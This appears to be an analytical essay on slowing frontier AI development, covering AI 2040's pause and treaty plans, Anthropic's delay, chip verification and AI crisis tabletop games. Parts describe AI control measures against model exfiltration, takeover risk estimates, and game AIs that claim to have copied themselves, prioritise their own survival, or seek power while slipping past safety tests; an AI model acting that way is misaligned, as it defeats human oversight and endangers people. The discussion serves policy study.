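In about 2030, government officials can see that AI is about to take over AI research completely, and they try to get the leading company to pause for safety work. The companies resist, and so does China. The government has no treaty and does not sabotage Chinese projects, so the pause depends on political pressure at home.

The pause comes during the intelligence explosion and lasts a few months. Researchers spend it on alignment and on control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do. For example, a control team might have other AIs watch everything a suspect model does, and slow the data centre's connections so much that copying the model out would take decades.

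Control is a more realistic aim than alignment for a pause of a few months, because a team can restrict an AI without understanding its goals. But Alexander (2026) says in *Introducing Plan A* that control measures would not work on a true superintelligence. These measures would make it safer to use AIs as researchers during the pause, but the country would still need to solve alignment before going further.

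*AI 2040* gives three reasons for rejecting Plan C. A few months is probably too little time. If it is enough, a few people will control the superintelligences. The risk of a third world war is also too high.

Plan D has the same three problems. In that version, AI research becomes fully automated in 2030, and superintelligence arrives by early 2031. Pausing for a few months improves the chance of keeping control of the AI, but it probably does much less about the other two problems. The same executives and officials are in charge after the pause. China can't check whether American researchers have stopped, and it has to prepare for them to start again.

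Mowshowitz describes Plan C as roughly *AI 2027* "with a bit more awareness". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee meets only after a whistleblower leaks a warning about Agent-4, whereas the officials in Plan C recognize the danger in advance. They could use the extra time to improve security and hire alignment researchers before the pause starts, which would make each month of the pause more useful.

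They might also find allies inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need the option to buy time. But *Pacing the Frontier* also describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a general slowdown. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that this "works only if it is done internationally". Many of these employees might therefore support Plan A but oppose Plan C.

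### Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and another of *AI 2040*'s authors, had made a similar comparison in 2025. Greenblatt sorted the plans by how much governments and companies were willing to do about misalignment:

| Greenblatt's plan | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries together | Spend about ten years on safety while AI improves slowly |
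| B | The US government | Secure a lead of one to three years for safety work |
| C | The leading company | Use its own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Use a limited amount of compute to reduce the risk |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to create the political will for a better plan |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

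Greenblatt's plan letters do not correspond exactly to those in *AI 2040*. In Greenblatt's Plan C a company decides to pause, while in *AI 2040*'s a national government does. This affects how long the pause can last, because a government could also stop the other American companies and would then have to worry only about China.

Greenblatt's company also tries to build AIs that it can trust to take over the safety research, even if the methods are "janky", or improvised and unreliable. This goal is more modest than solving alignment in a few months. If the company succeeds, the AIs can work fast enough to do years of further research in the months that remain. Clymer's Magma has a similar goal.

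The dispute over whether a few months is enough is therefore partly about what people have to finish before AIs take over the research. Lifland does not think AI companies are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AIs speeding up the work. A company that wrongly trusted AIs with its research would be worse off than one that knew it had run out of time.

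### How long a leader can pause

A simple calculation, not from *AI 2040*, gives the longest pause a leader can take before a rival passes it. It assumes everyone works at a constant speed, measured in months of ordinary human research per calendar month.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead of a rival that works at speed r. The rival needs L months to reach the leader's current capability, so the gap is L × r months of ordinary research. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in L months. If the leader continues at a lower speed s, the gap shrinks by r − s each month, and the rival catches up after L × r / (r − s) months.

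If a company with a two-month lead works at speed 5 while its rival works at speed 10, the gap starts at 20 months of research and shrinks by five every month. The rival catches up in four months, compared with two if the leader stopped. But the leader does 20 months of capability research in that time and ends up with a much more capable AI than the one it was worried about. A company that suspects its current model should therefore probably stop, as the safety team in *AI 2027* wanted, rather than slow down.

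Slowing down can be better than stopping for a leader that needs a lot of safety work in general. Suppose the leader's top speed is 25, as OpenBrain's is in August 2027, and that cutting its speed by a given share frees the same share of its staff and chips. If it stops, it gets two months of full-time safety work before the rival catches up. At speed 5, it spends 80% of its staff and chips on safety for four months, which equals 3.2 months of full-time work.

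At speed 10, the leader can spend 60% of its resources on safety indefinitely without losing any of its lead, because its top speed is higher than the rival's. This is close to Lifland's fallback of developing AI as slowly as possible without losing to China. This approach doesn't help a leader whose top speed is also 10. At half speed, that leader spends 50% of its resources on safety for four months, which gives it the same two months of full-time safety work as stopping. The leading American companies were nearly level in late 2026, so each is probably closer to the second case.

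Speeds do not stay constant, and a leader usually cannot keep its work completely secret. The next table shows how long the leader has before the rival catches up, starting from the same two-month lead:

| What changes | If the leader stops | If the leader works at speed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 months | 4 months |
| The rival doubles its speed after one month | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| The leader shares research that closes a quarter of the gap | 1.5 months | 3 months |
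| The rival adopts the leader's safety methods and slows to speed 7 | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| Thieves copy the leader's best system after one month | 1 month | 1 month |

The rival's behaviour matters more if the leader slows down than if it stops completely. If the rival slows from 10 to 7, a leader that has slowed down gets six more months, while one that has stopped gets less than one. A leader that slows down therefore has more to gain from persuading its rival to be careful, and it should share methods that make AI safer without making it more capable.

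Theft removes any advantage that slowing down has over stopping. It would also erase the lead of a company that kept racing, so the risk of theft is a reason to improve security first, or to use the lead while it lasts, but not in itself a reason to race.

A rival may also be relying on the leader's work. Some companies use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder, and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind as a result.

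Copying helps a rival catch up but not get ahead. Suppose copying accounts for six of the ten months of progress the rival makes each month. If the leader stops, the rival still reaches the leader's level in two months, but then makes only four months of progress per month. A month later it is four months ahead instead of ten. A leader that overran its pause would have fallen behind by much less than in the constant-speed calculation.

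### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down some of its own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described two measures:

- The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage of training in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text.
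- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Anthropic wanted its next models to meet a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then manage. It planned to use the six weeks mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

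OpenBrain's committee slows down only after detectors show its AI thinking about takeover. Anthropic delayed training its next model without such evidence about that model, which did not exist yet. Its delay is some evidence that a company can slow down voluntarily despite competition, though delaying by six weeks is a much easier decision than giving up the lead.

Amodei does not want Anthropic to slow down much further alone. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

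The commenter who mentioned distillation defended this position with rough odds. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when another company does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

But the same odds can favour a short pause. Suppose a pause would raise Anthropic's own chance from 80% to 90%, but might let another company, whose own chance is 60%, take the lead. The pause would be worth taking if the risk of losing the lead were below one in three, because at exactly one in three the overall chance is still 80% (⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60%). The 90% is invented, and a company that trusts itself more than its rivals may be too quick to accept the 80% and 60%.

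Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. A third replied that if the company were using its public statement as cover for racing, an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who may be able to check.

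A national pause under Plan C would face the same suspicion, with much more at stake. An American company's staff can talk to journalists and its evaluators can publish reports, but China might not believe either and would want evidence it could check itself.

The announcement does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Parekh relayed a Reuters report that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. The first commenter also thought that OpenAI had slowed by about as much that autumn because of safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival.

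### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff and existing AIs can still run experiments, find better algorithms and improve current models. For about six weeks, they will lack only the help that the next model would have given them.

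A rough calculation, much simpler than the Project's model, shows how a six-week delay can lose only days of progress. If the new model would have made research 5% faster than the current one does, working without it for 42 days loses about two days of progress. At 7%, the loss is about three days. If AI already contributed so much that a new model would make research 20% faster, the same delay would lose more than eight days.

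Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is hard to reconcile with the Project's estimate if both describe the same race. If the delay barely slows Anthropic's research, it hardly reduces the company's research lead either. But Anthropic may have to sell an older model for six weeks longer than planned, which could be expensive even if the delay has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

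The estimate of two or three days also leaves out most of what Anthropic says the delay is for. Weights that do not exist yet cannot be stolen, and if better security is in place by January, it will protect the next model from the start, even if that model reaches every later milestone almost on schedule. Alignment improvements could help in the same way. The delay's value depends mainly on how much the security and alignment teams get done in the extra weeks, which a forecast of arrival dates does not measure. The commenter who raised distillation also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might matter more than the delay.

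In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) warns that a training delay creates an "algorithmic overhang". During the delay, researchers keep finding better methods, and the next model can use all of them at once. That model may then improve on the last one by more than it would have without the delay. Karnofsky worried most about sudden jumps of this kind.

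Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will influence other companies, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

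This could make a short delay worth far more than a few days if other companies copied it. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into both races, and considers even its best safety practices woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, so his argument gives Anthropic some reason to be careful but only a weak reason to stay ahead.

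### Waiting after every new model

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The purpose is to prevent AIs from designing their own successors, one after another, without human involvement or understanding.

Lifland estimated the effect of such waits on two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

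| Length of each wait | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. The delays are longer for later milestones because more generations of AI come before them, and the wait applies to each new generation.

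Gould and Bostock point out that research does not stop during a wait, because the company continues with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly less capable. They do not think a 60-day wait would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

Others want the companies to stop completely. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h. He assumed, optimistically, that AI would need six more generations to reach the critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one.

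Waiting also gives safety teams time to test a model before it starts changing its successors. But 14 days may be too short for the most important tests, such as seeing how a model behaves on a task that takes longer than two weeks. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those that appear only when many AIs work together or when one AI works on a long task.

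annawang proposes a stricter rule that outsiders could check. A developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. The developer could continue to train the model during the wait, which would avoid the overhang that a training delay creates. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one particular version, for example to stop another AI that was already causing harm.

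The estimates may explain why Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than the one Amodei wants in law. By the time AI can fully automate AI research, a 14-day wait would shorten Anthropic's lead by about two weeks if no other company waited. A wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten it by about two months, which might be its whole lead. If every American company had to wait, none of them would lose ground to the others.

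A much longer wait might provide the year or two that Amodei wanted. annawang mentions an idea from the AI Futures Project that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier should do AI research. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 times the length of the wait. If that ratio held, a nine-month wait would delay it by about nineteen months. The delay would probably be somewhat shorter, since the ratio is already lower for a 60-day wait than for a 14-day one.

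No company could follow such a rule alone for long. If the leading companies are about level, the one following the rule would be doing its research with AI nine months behind its competitors'. American law could impose the rule on all American companies, but it would not apply in China, and nine months might be the whole American lead.

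## Slowing down by treaty: AI 2040's Plan A

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which would bind China as well as the United States. In the story, the American President proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and China agrees.

According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide to the scenario, all new training then stops for the rest of the year while inspectors count chips and install monitoring equipment. Research restarts in 2030 under shared rules. Companies improve their AIs gradually until 2035, when the best ones match top human experts in every field. The companies pause at that level to work on alignment, and in 2040 they begin to move carefully towards superintelligence.

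### What the leader gives up and what it keeps

Under "total research transparency", the leading company loses its secrets because every company has to publish how it designs and trains its models. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anyone could see roughly what a company's own researchers can see, and could run any experiment they can run. A company with a three-month lead in 2029 could not keep it for long. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several leading companies in one country are still "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all.

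The company also has to develop AI more slowly. The countries in the deal, known as the Consortium, limit how capable AIs may be and raise the limit at the same rate everywhere. AIs may help with research, but no company may let them improve one another as fast as they can. The Consortium prefers progress to come from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot take back an idea once it is published.

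The company keeps its customers and their privacy, because only research and training become public. It also keeps its models' weights, since the plan bans companies from releasing those of advanced models. A rival can read how the leader trained its AI but must pay for its own training run. The leader's country, the United States, also keeps an advantage, with 35% of the world's compute and robots. China gets 20%, and other countries share the rest.

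The leader would also be selling to a booming economy, since American output grows by about 50% in 2032 alone under Plan A. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts such growth is realistic. If he is right, the deal would compensate companies less for what they give up, but the safety argument would not change.

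### Why the leader can afford to be careful

If OpenBrain, the leading company in *AI 2027*, were under Plan A and shut Agent-4 down for six months after seeing the same warning signs, its rivals would have to publish whatever they discovered in that time. The limit on capability would also stop them from racing on to superintelligence. OpenBrain would lose customers and money but not control over the future, and it could then catch up by adopting its rivals' methods.

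Its rivals would also see the warning signs and could check their own systems. Everyone would have more time to find a remedy. Lifland made rough estimates of how Plan A compares with a race, and Hamamoto gives these figures:

| | Plan A | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | About 6 years | About 1 year |
| Work by safety researchers | 1 million person-years | 200 person-years |
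| Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | 72% | 25% |
| Chance of a great future | 42% | 10% |

Lifland is not at all confident in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than racing.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained why so much time might be necessary. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain their models in a different way. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might finish in a few years. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he would expect a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

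Alexander also expects companies under Plan A to keep their models' reasoning readable, because they would no longer have to rush. If one company started work on neuralese, everyone could see it and object.

The deal does not require the leading company's consent, so it could bind even one that would rather race, as Karnofsky thinks some developers would. Each government regulates its own companies, and manufacturers may send new AI chips only to licensed data centres, where inspectors from several countries work. A company that refused to publish its research would get no new chips. A company that wanted to race could still try to persuade the President not to sign the deal.

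Other companies might prefer a slowdown that applies to everyone. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed their employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. He found this very encouraging, though supporting a general request is much easier than publishing one's best research.

### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

Neither government has to trust the other, because AI chips are hard to hide. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres, according to 80,000 Hours.

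Hamamoto describes a count measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 of these, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year the count includes every company with more than about 2,800. Inspectors cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling and discarded chips. They find half of the missing chips with the help of satellite images, and both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

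Inspectors must also check what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than answering customers' questions does, so slow connections between chips can make a data centre almost useless for training. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

This equipment is not ready. Alexander estimated in July 2026 that it would take one to two years to develop. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that a treaty to pause training would probably still mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Under such a treaty, a leading company would lose its sales as well as its research until the equipment arrived. Developing the equipment now would therefore make a treaty cheaper for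 the companies with the most to lose.

A country might still hide some chips and race in secret. In the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% of the compute that went into research before the deal.

Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that AI research goes about three times slower with ten times less compute. With 200 times less, the covert project would need about twelve years to do work that would have taken a year in an open race, and by then the deal would have served its purpose.

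This calculation is sensitive to the number of hidden chips. Alexander estimates that inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips, or 3 million H100-equivalents. With that many hidden chips, the same rule gives only about five years, although the AI Futures Project's more detailed model gives more than a decade. The rule also leaves out the methods that other companies publish, which would help a secret project as much as an honest one.

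AI 2040 estimates that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and succeeding, and concludes that trying would not be worthwhile. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, because slowing America down would be a victory in itself. But China would benefit from the slowdown even without cheating, and could lose that benefit if inspectors caught it cheating.

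### Destroying the new data centres

A deal that lasts several years creates a new danger because world compute keeps growing. It reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, more than 200 times as much as in 2029. By Kokotajlo's rule, AI research could then go more than twelve times as fast. If the deal collapsed and both countries raced, they might make as much progress in a month as they would have made in a year in 2029.

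If the deal breaks down, Plan A calls for destroying all the data centres that countries have built since the deal began. Each new one has a kill switch that the rival government can use. In case the switches fail, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily seize them. Each owner would wreck its chips rather than let the other side have them. Kokotajlo hopes that both countries would then have less reason to fire missiles at each other.

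Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the threat was credible because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Plan A keeps the threat but has both countries arrange the means of destruction in advance, so neither has to break into the other's data centres or bomb them.

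The threat may be less reliable than the nuclear threat it is modelled on. Radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no equally clear sign that a country is about to build a dangerous AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that governments would depend on experts who often disagree. Governments might also use the switches for other reasons. If China's economy came to rely less on AI than America's, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' new data centres.

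The leading company can be careful only while it expects the deal to last, because it would also lose its lead if the deal collapsed. Destroying the new chips would not erase what everyone had learned from its published research. The company would be back to its 2029 data centres, but dozens of companies would know how to build what only a few could have built before. Its investors would also know that a foreign government could destroy their most valuable property at any time.

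### When the two governments disagree

In 2031, a Chinese company in the story makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works. This would be very valuable, but it would also undermine the safety tests, because an AI could change after passing them. Chinese regulators want to allow it, but American regulators want to ban it. The US President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States bans it too.

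The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. Treaties usually limit how countries may settle disputes, as World Trade Organization rules do. Under Plan A, a country would give its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy, without knowing what steps would come between a complaint and the use of that power. The critique also questions why the Consortium's decisions would be wise if they simply reflected each member's bargaining strength.

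Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to include. He would welcome a better procedure, but he thinks openness and deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each case as it came up. That is a reasonable defence of the rules for a minor dispute, but a weaker answer to a government deciding whether to sign, which would have to consider the worst dispute it could imagine.

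### Published ideas and cheaper AI

Some readers think Plan A limits the wrong thing. If researchers can share their ideas freely, they may find a much more efficient way to train AI, and someone could then build a superintelligence with too few chips for inspectors to notice. These readers would restrict publication or ban new AI companies rather than make all research transparent.

AI 2040's Plan A answers that companies would have less reason to look for such methods if they had to give them away. It adds that regulators could spot a dangerous line of research and ban it early, as they do with continual learning in the scenario. Past breakthroughs weaken the first argument. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret. Researchers may keep looking for better methods because they want recognition, or because being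 first by a few months is still profitable.

Alexander accepts that better chips and algorithms will eventually make the deal impossible to enforce, and gives this as a reason to finish the work within a couple of decades. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If a method that needs little compute takes twenty years to find, Plan A may be over by then, but if someone publishes one in 2032, counting large data centres will no longer be enough to enforce the deal.

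### Whether China would sign, and who would hold the power

The authors expect China to agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. If China does not expect to lose, it might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

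Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken the case for China to sign. But if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The country that is behind usually gains most from a slowdown, so at least one side should be interested at any time. A deal requires both to be interested at once, so the shared fear of losing control of AI would have to persuade the country that is ahead.

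Critics also worry about how governments would use the deal's inspection system. Inspectors could install devices that copy data passing through a data centre's cables, which in principle would let governments read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan would guarantee that nobody stores customers' conversations, but only on systems totalling at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The limit for systems without this guarantee is 100 billion H100-equivalents.

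A government might keep the parts of Plan A that help it watch its rival and drop the parts that protect the public. One reader of the critique argued that governments and companies carrying out any such plan would always have a reason to do this. A government that decides who gets chips could also use that power to control the leading company without formally taking it over.

Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a full shutdown, and that the plan would still work if far more conversations were private. He also thinks publishing research makes abuses easier to notice. Outsiders could notice if a regulator punished one company for something it allowed another to do, or check whether a company had trained its chatbot to favour a political candidate. These protections depend on governments continuing to publish the information, so they are weakest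 against the governments that most need watching.

Plan A spreads power among companies and countries more than wealth among people. Fees on compute and robots pay every American adult $45,000 in 2032, while people elsewhere get an average of $1,200. The authors do not consider this fair and call it "a concession to political reality".

### Shutting down instead

In Plan S, the United States and China agree to a worldwide ban on developing more capable AI. People keep using existing AIs, and usage roughly doubles because chips once used to train new models now run existing ones. Governments also ban research into better algorithms, which becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Covert projects appear, but AI improves at least ten times more slowly than before.

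The leading company would keep its products but lose the prospect of better ones. It would also have less to fear from rivals, because none could legally overtake it.

The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so regulators would have fewer chances to make mistakes. But they expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse within about a decade. Researchers would have learned less about alignment in the meantime, because they would not have had more capable AIs to study. The race would then restart with much the same dangers.

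The choice therefore depends partly on how long treaties last. Alexander points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have about a 57% chance of surviving the eleven years Plan A needs and about a 28% chance of surviving the 25 years that some supporters of a shutdown want.

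Some readers propose making a shutdown last longer by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines those factories need. Inspectors could then look for new factories, which are much harder to hide than a new algorithm. One author thought this might be at least as good as Plan A. But a secret project would matter more if everyone else had stopped. A hidden group with 100,000 chips falls far behind the public companies in Plan A, but it could slowly pull ahead of them in a shutdown.

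### How likely the authors think it is

Cotra calls Plan A the most comprehensive account of how things could go really well if superintelligence is close and alignment is very hard. Its authors still think governments probably won't adopt it. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance between 3% and 15%, and all five considered a race the most likely outcome. 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it.

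Kokotajlo became slightly more hopeful after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for a race from 30% to 20%. He still does not expect the world to solve the main problems in time.

Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events. In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China make a deal, but by August he thought serious American regulation should probably come first. It might be easier to pass, and China might be more willing to join a system that was already working. It would also slow Chinese companies, which would have fewer American methods to copy and weaker American models to learn from.

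*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes one way to start. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and regulators would limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, research would continue at a little over half its former speed.

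A leading company would find this much easier to accept than Plan A, since it could keep its methods secret and would have more chips to earn money with. But it would have a reason to disguise research as something else. Dean and Larsen concluded that their basic method of checking would not withstand determined cheating, and that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

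## Exercises in which people play the leading company

Tabletop exercises differ from written scenarios in that a player, not the author, decides whether the leading company accepts limits on its research or finds ways around them. The player has about half an hour to think, and the people playing rival companies may be lying.

### How a session works

The AI Futures Project built a tabletop exercise that other groups now run. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the version announced by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Players play the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, the company's leadership, and the company's safety team. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and a session takes three to four hours.

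A referee called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, decides what happens when players' plans conflict, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. For example, if the company tries to contain its AI and the AI claims to have already copied itself elsewhere, the referee might give the claim a 30% chance of being true and roll.

The players do not control how fast AI improves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes a session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* in which AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI, and dice determined its values. The resulting AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler says an obvious weakness of the format is that a human has to think up a superintelligence's plans.

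There seems to be no public count of how often the leading company raced, paused or made a deal in the 25 or so exercises behind *AI 2027*, so it is hard to know how strongly they support the scenario's story. Accounts by individual players are more informative.

### Two games with different governments in charge

One player compared two of the Project's games. In the first, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, while companies and other governments behaved as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

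The player thought bargaining power explained much of the difference. When the United States proposes a pause, China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because otherwise it will probably lose the race. In the first game China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of the United States to support it. China has little to offer when it proposes a pause itself, because the United States is ahead and not afraid.

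The leading company's caution also failed in the second game. American safety tests checked mainly for outrageous behaviour. This AI sought power but had some ethical limits, so it did nothing outrageous. Instead, it gained influence by advising people and exploiting their conflicts.

This supports the idea behind Plan A that the leading country has to want the deal. But the evidence is only one game of each kind, and the second began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try again.

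### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The best record of repeated play comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States have developed since 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to twelve players. At least 39 included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and AI companies arranged four of the 43 games.

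Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. A turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, such as recruiting researchers or blockading Taiwan, and decides what AI research to do. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and can hide moves from everyone but the referee.

Research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, the referee considers how much safety research has gone into it, and a dice roll usually settles whether it is safe. A team can win by deploying such a system safely, or by getting far enough ahead in money or in military, diplomatic or cyber power. Everyone loses if a team deploys an unsafe system or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and often drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth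 turn.

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced one another when all research was public | Almost always |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly | A few games |
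| A team delayed deploying its finished system because of safety fears | Never |

The last result is striking because in almost every game the referee explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay. Companies often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it until they were close to finishing.

The rules may explain part of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's system has a 60% chance of being safe. Waiting a turn would raise this to 80%, but a rival would have a 50% chance of deploying first, with a system that has a 60% chance of being safe. If the company deploys now, its chance of winning and the world's chance of a safe outcome are both 60%. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 40% (0.5 × 80%), but the world's chance of a safe outcome rises to 70% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60%). A team that plays to win should therefore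 deploy now, even though waiting is safer for everyone.

Real companies have a similar incentive, but they can come second and still do good business. Their executives also have to live with what happens after their systems are finished, whereas teams in the game often finish theirs on the final turn.

Some teams paused earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such caution may be less realistic. These earlier pauses still suggest that a company is more likely to stop if it decides to before it has a finished system and a rival close behind.

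### What came before cooperation

In the games with the best chance of a good ending, players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then signed agreements with strong verification. Governments usually had to bring their companies into line by nationalising them or forming partnerships with them. Last-minute negotiations usually failed.

It also helped if both sides promised to respect each other's independence after one of them had built the AI. Without such a promise, the side that was behind often felt justified in attacking. Aschenbrenner would offer China a similar promise, but only once it was clear that the United States would win, which would often have been too late in these games.

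Signing an agreement was not enough either. The referee sometimes asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating easier if the players had put little work into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. This could happen even if most players were honest. If each of four teams independently keeps its word 80% of the time, all four do so only 41% of the time.

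### Officials facing an AI crisis

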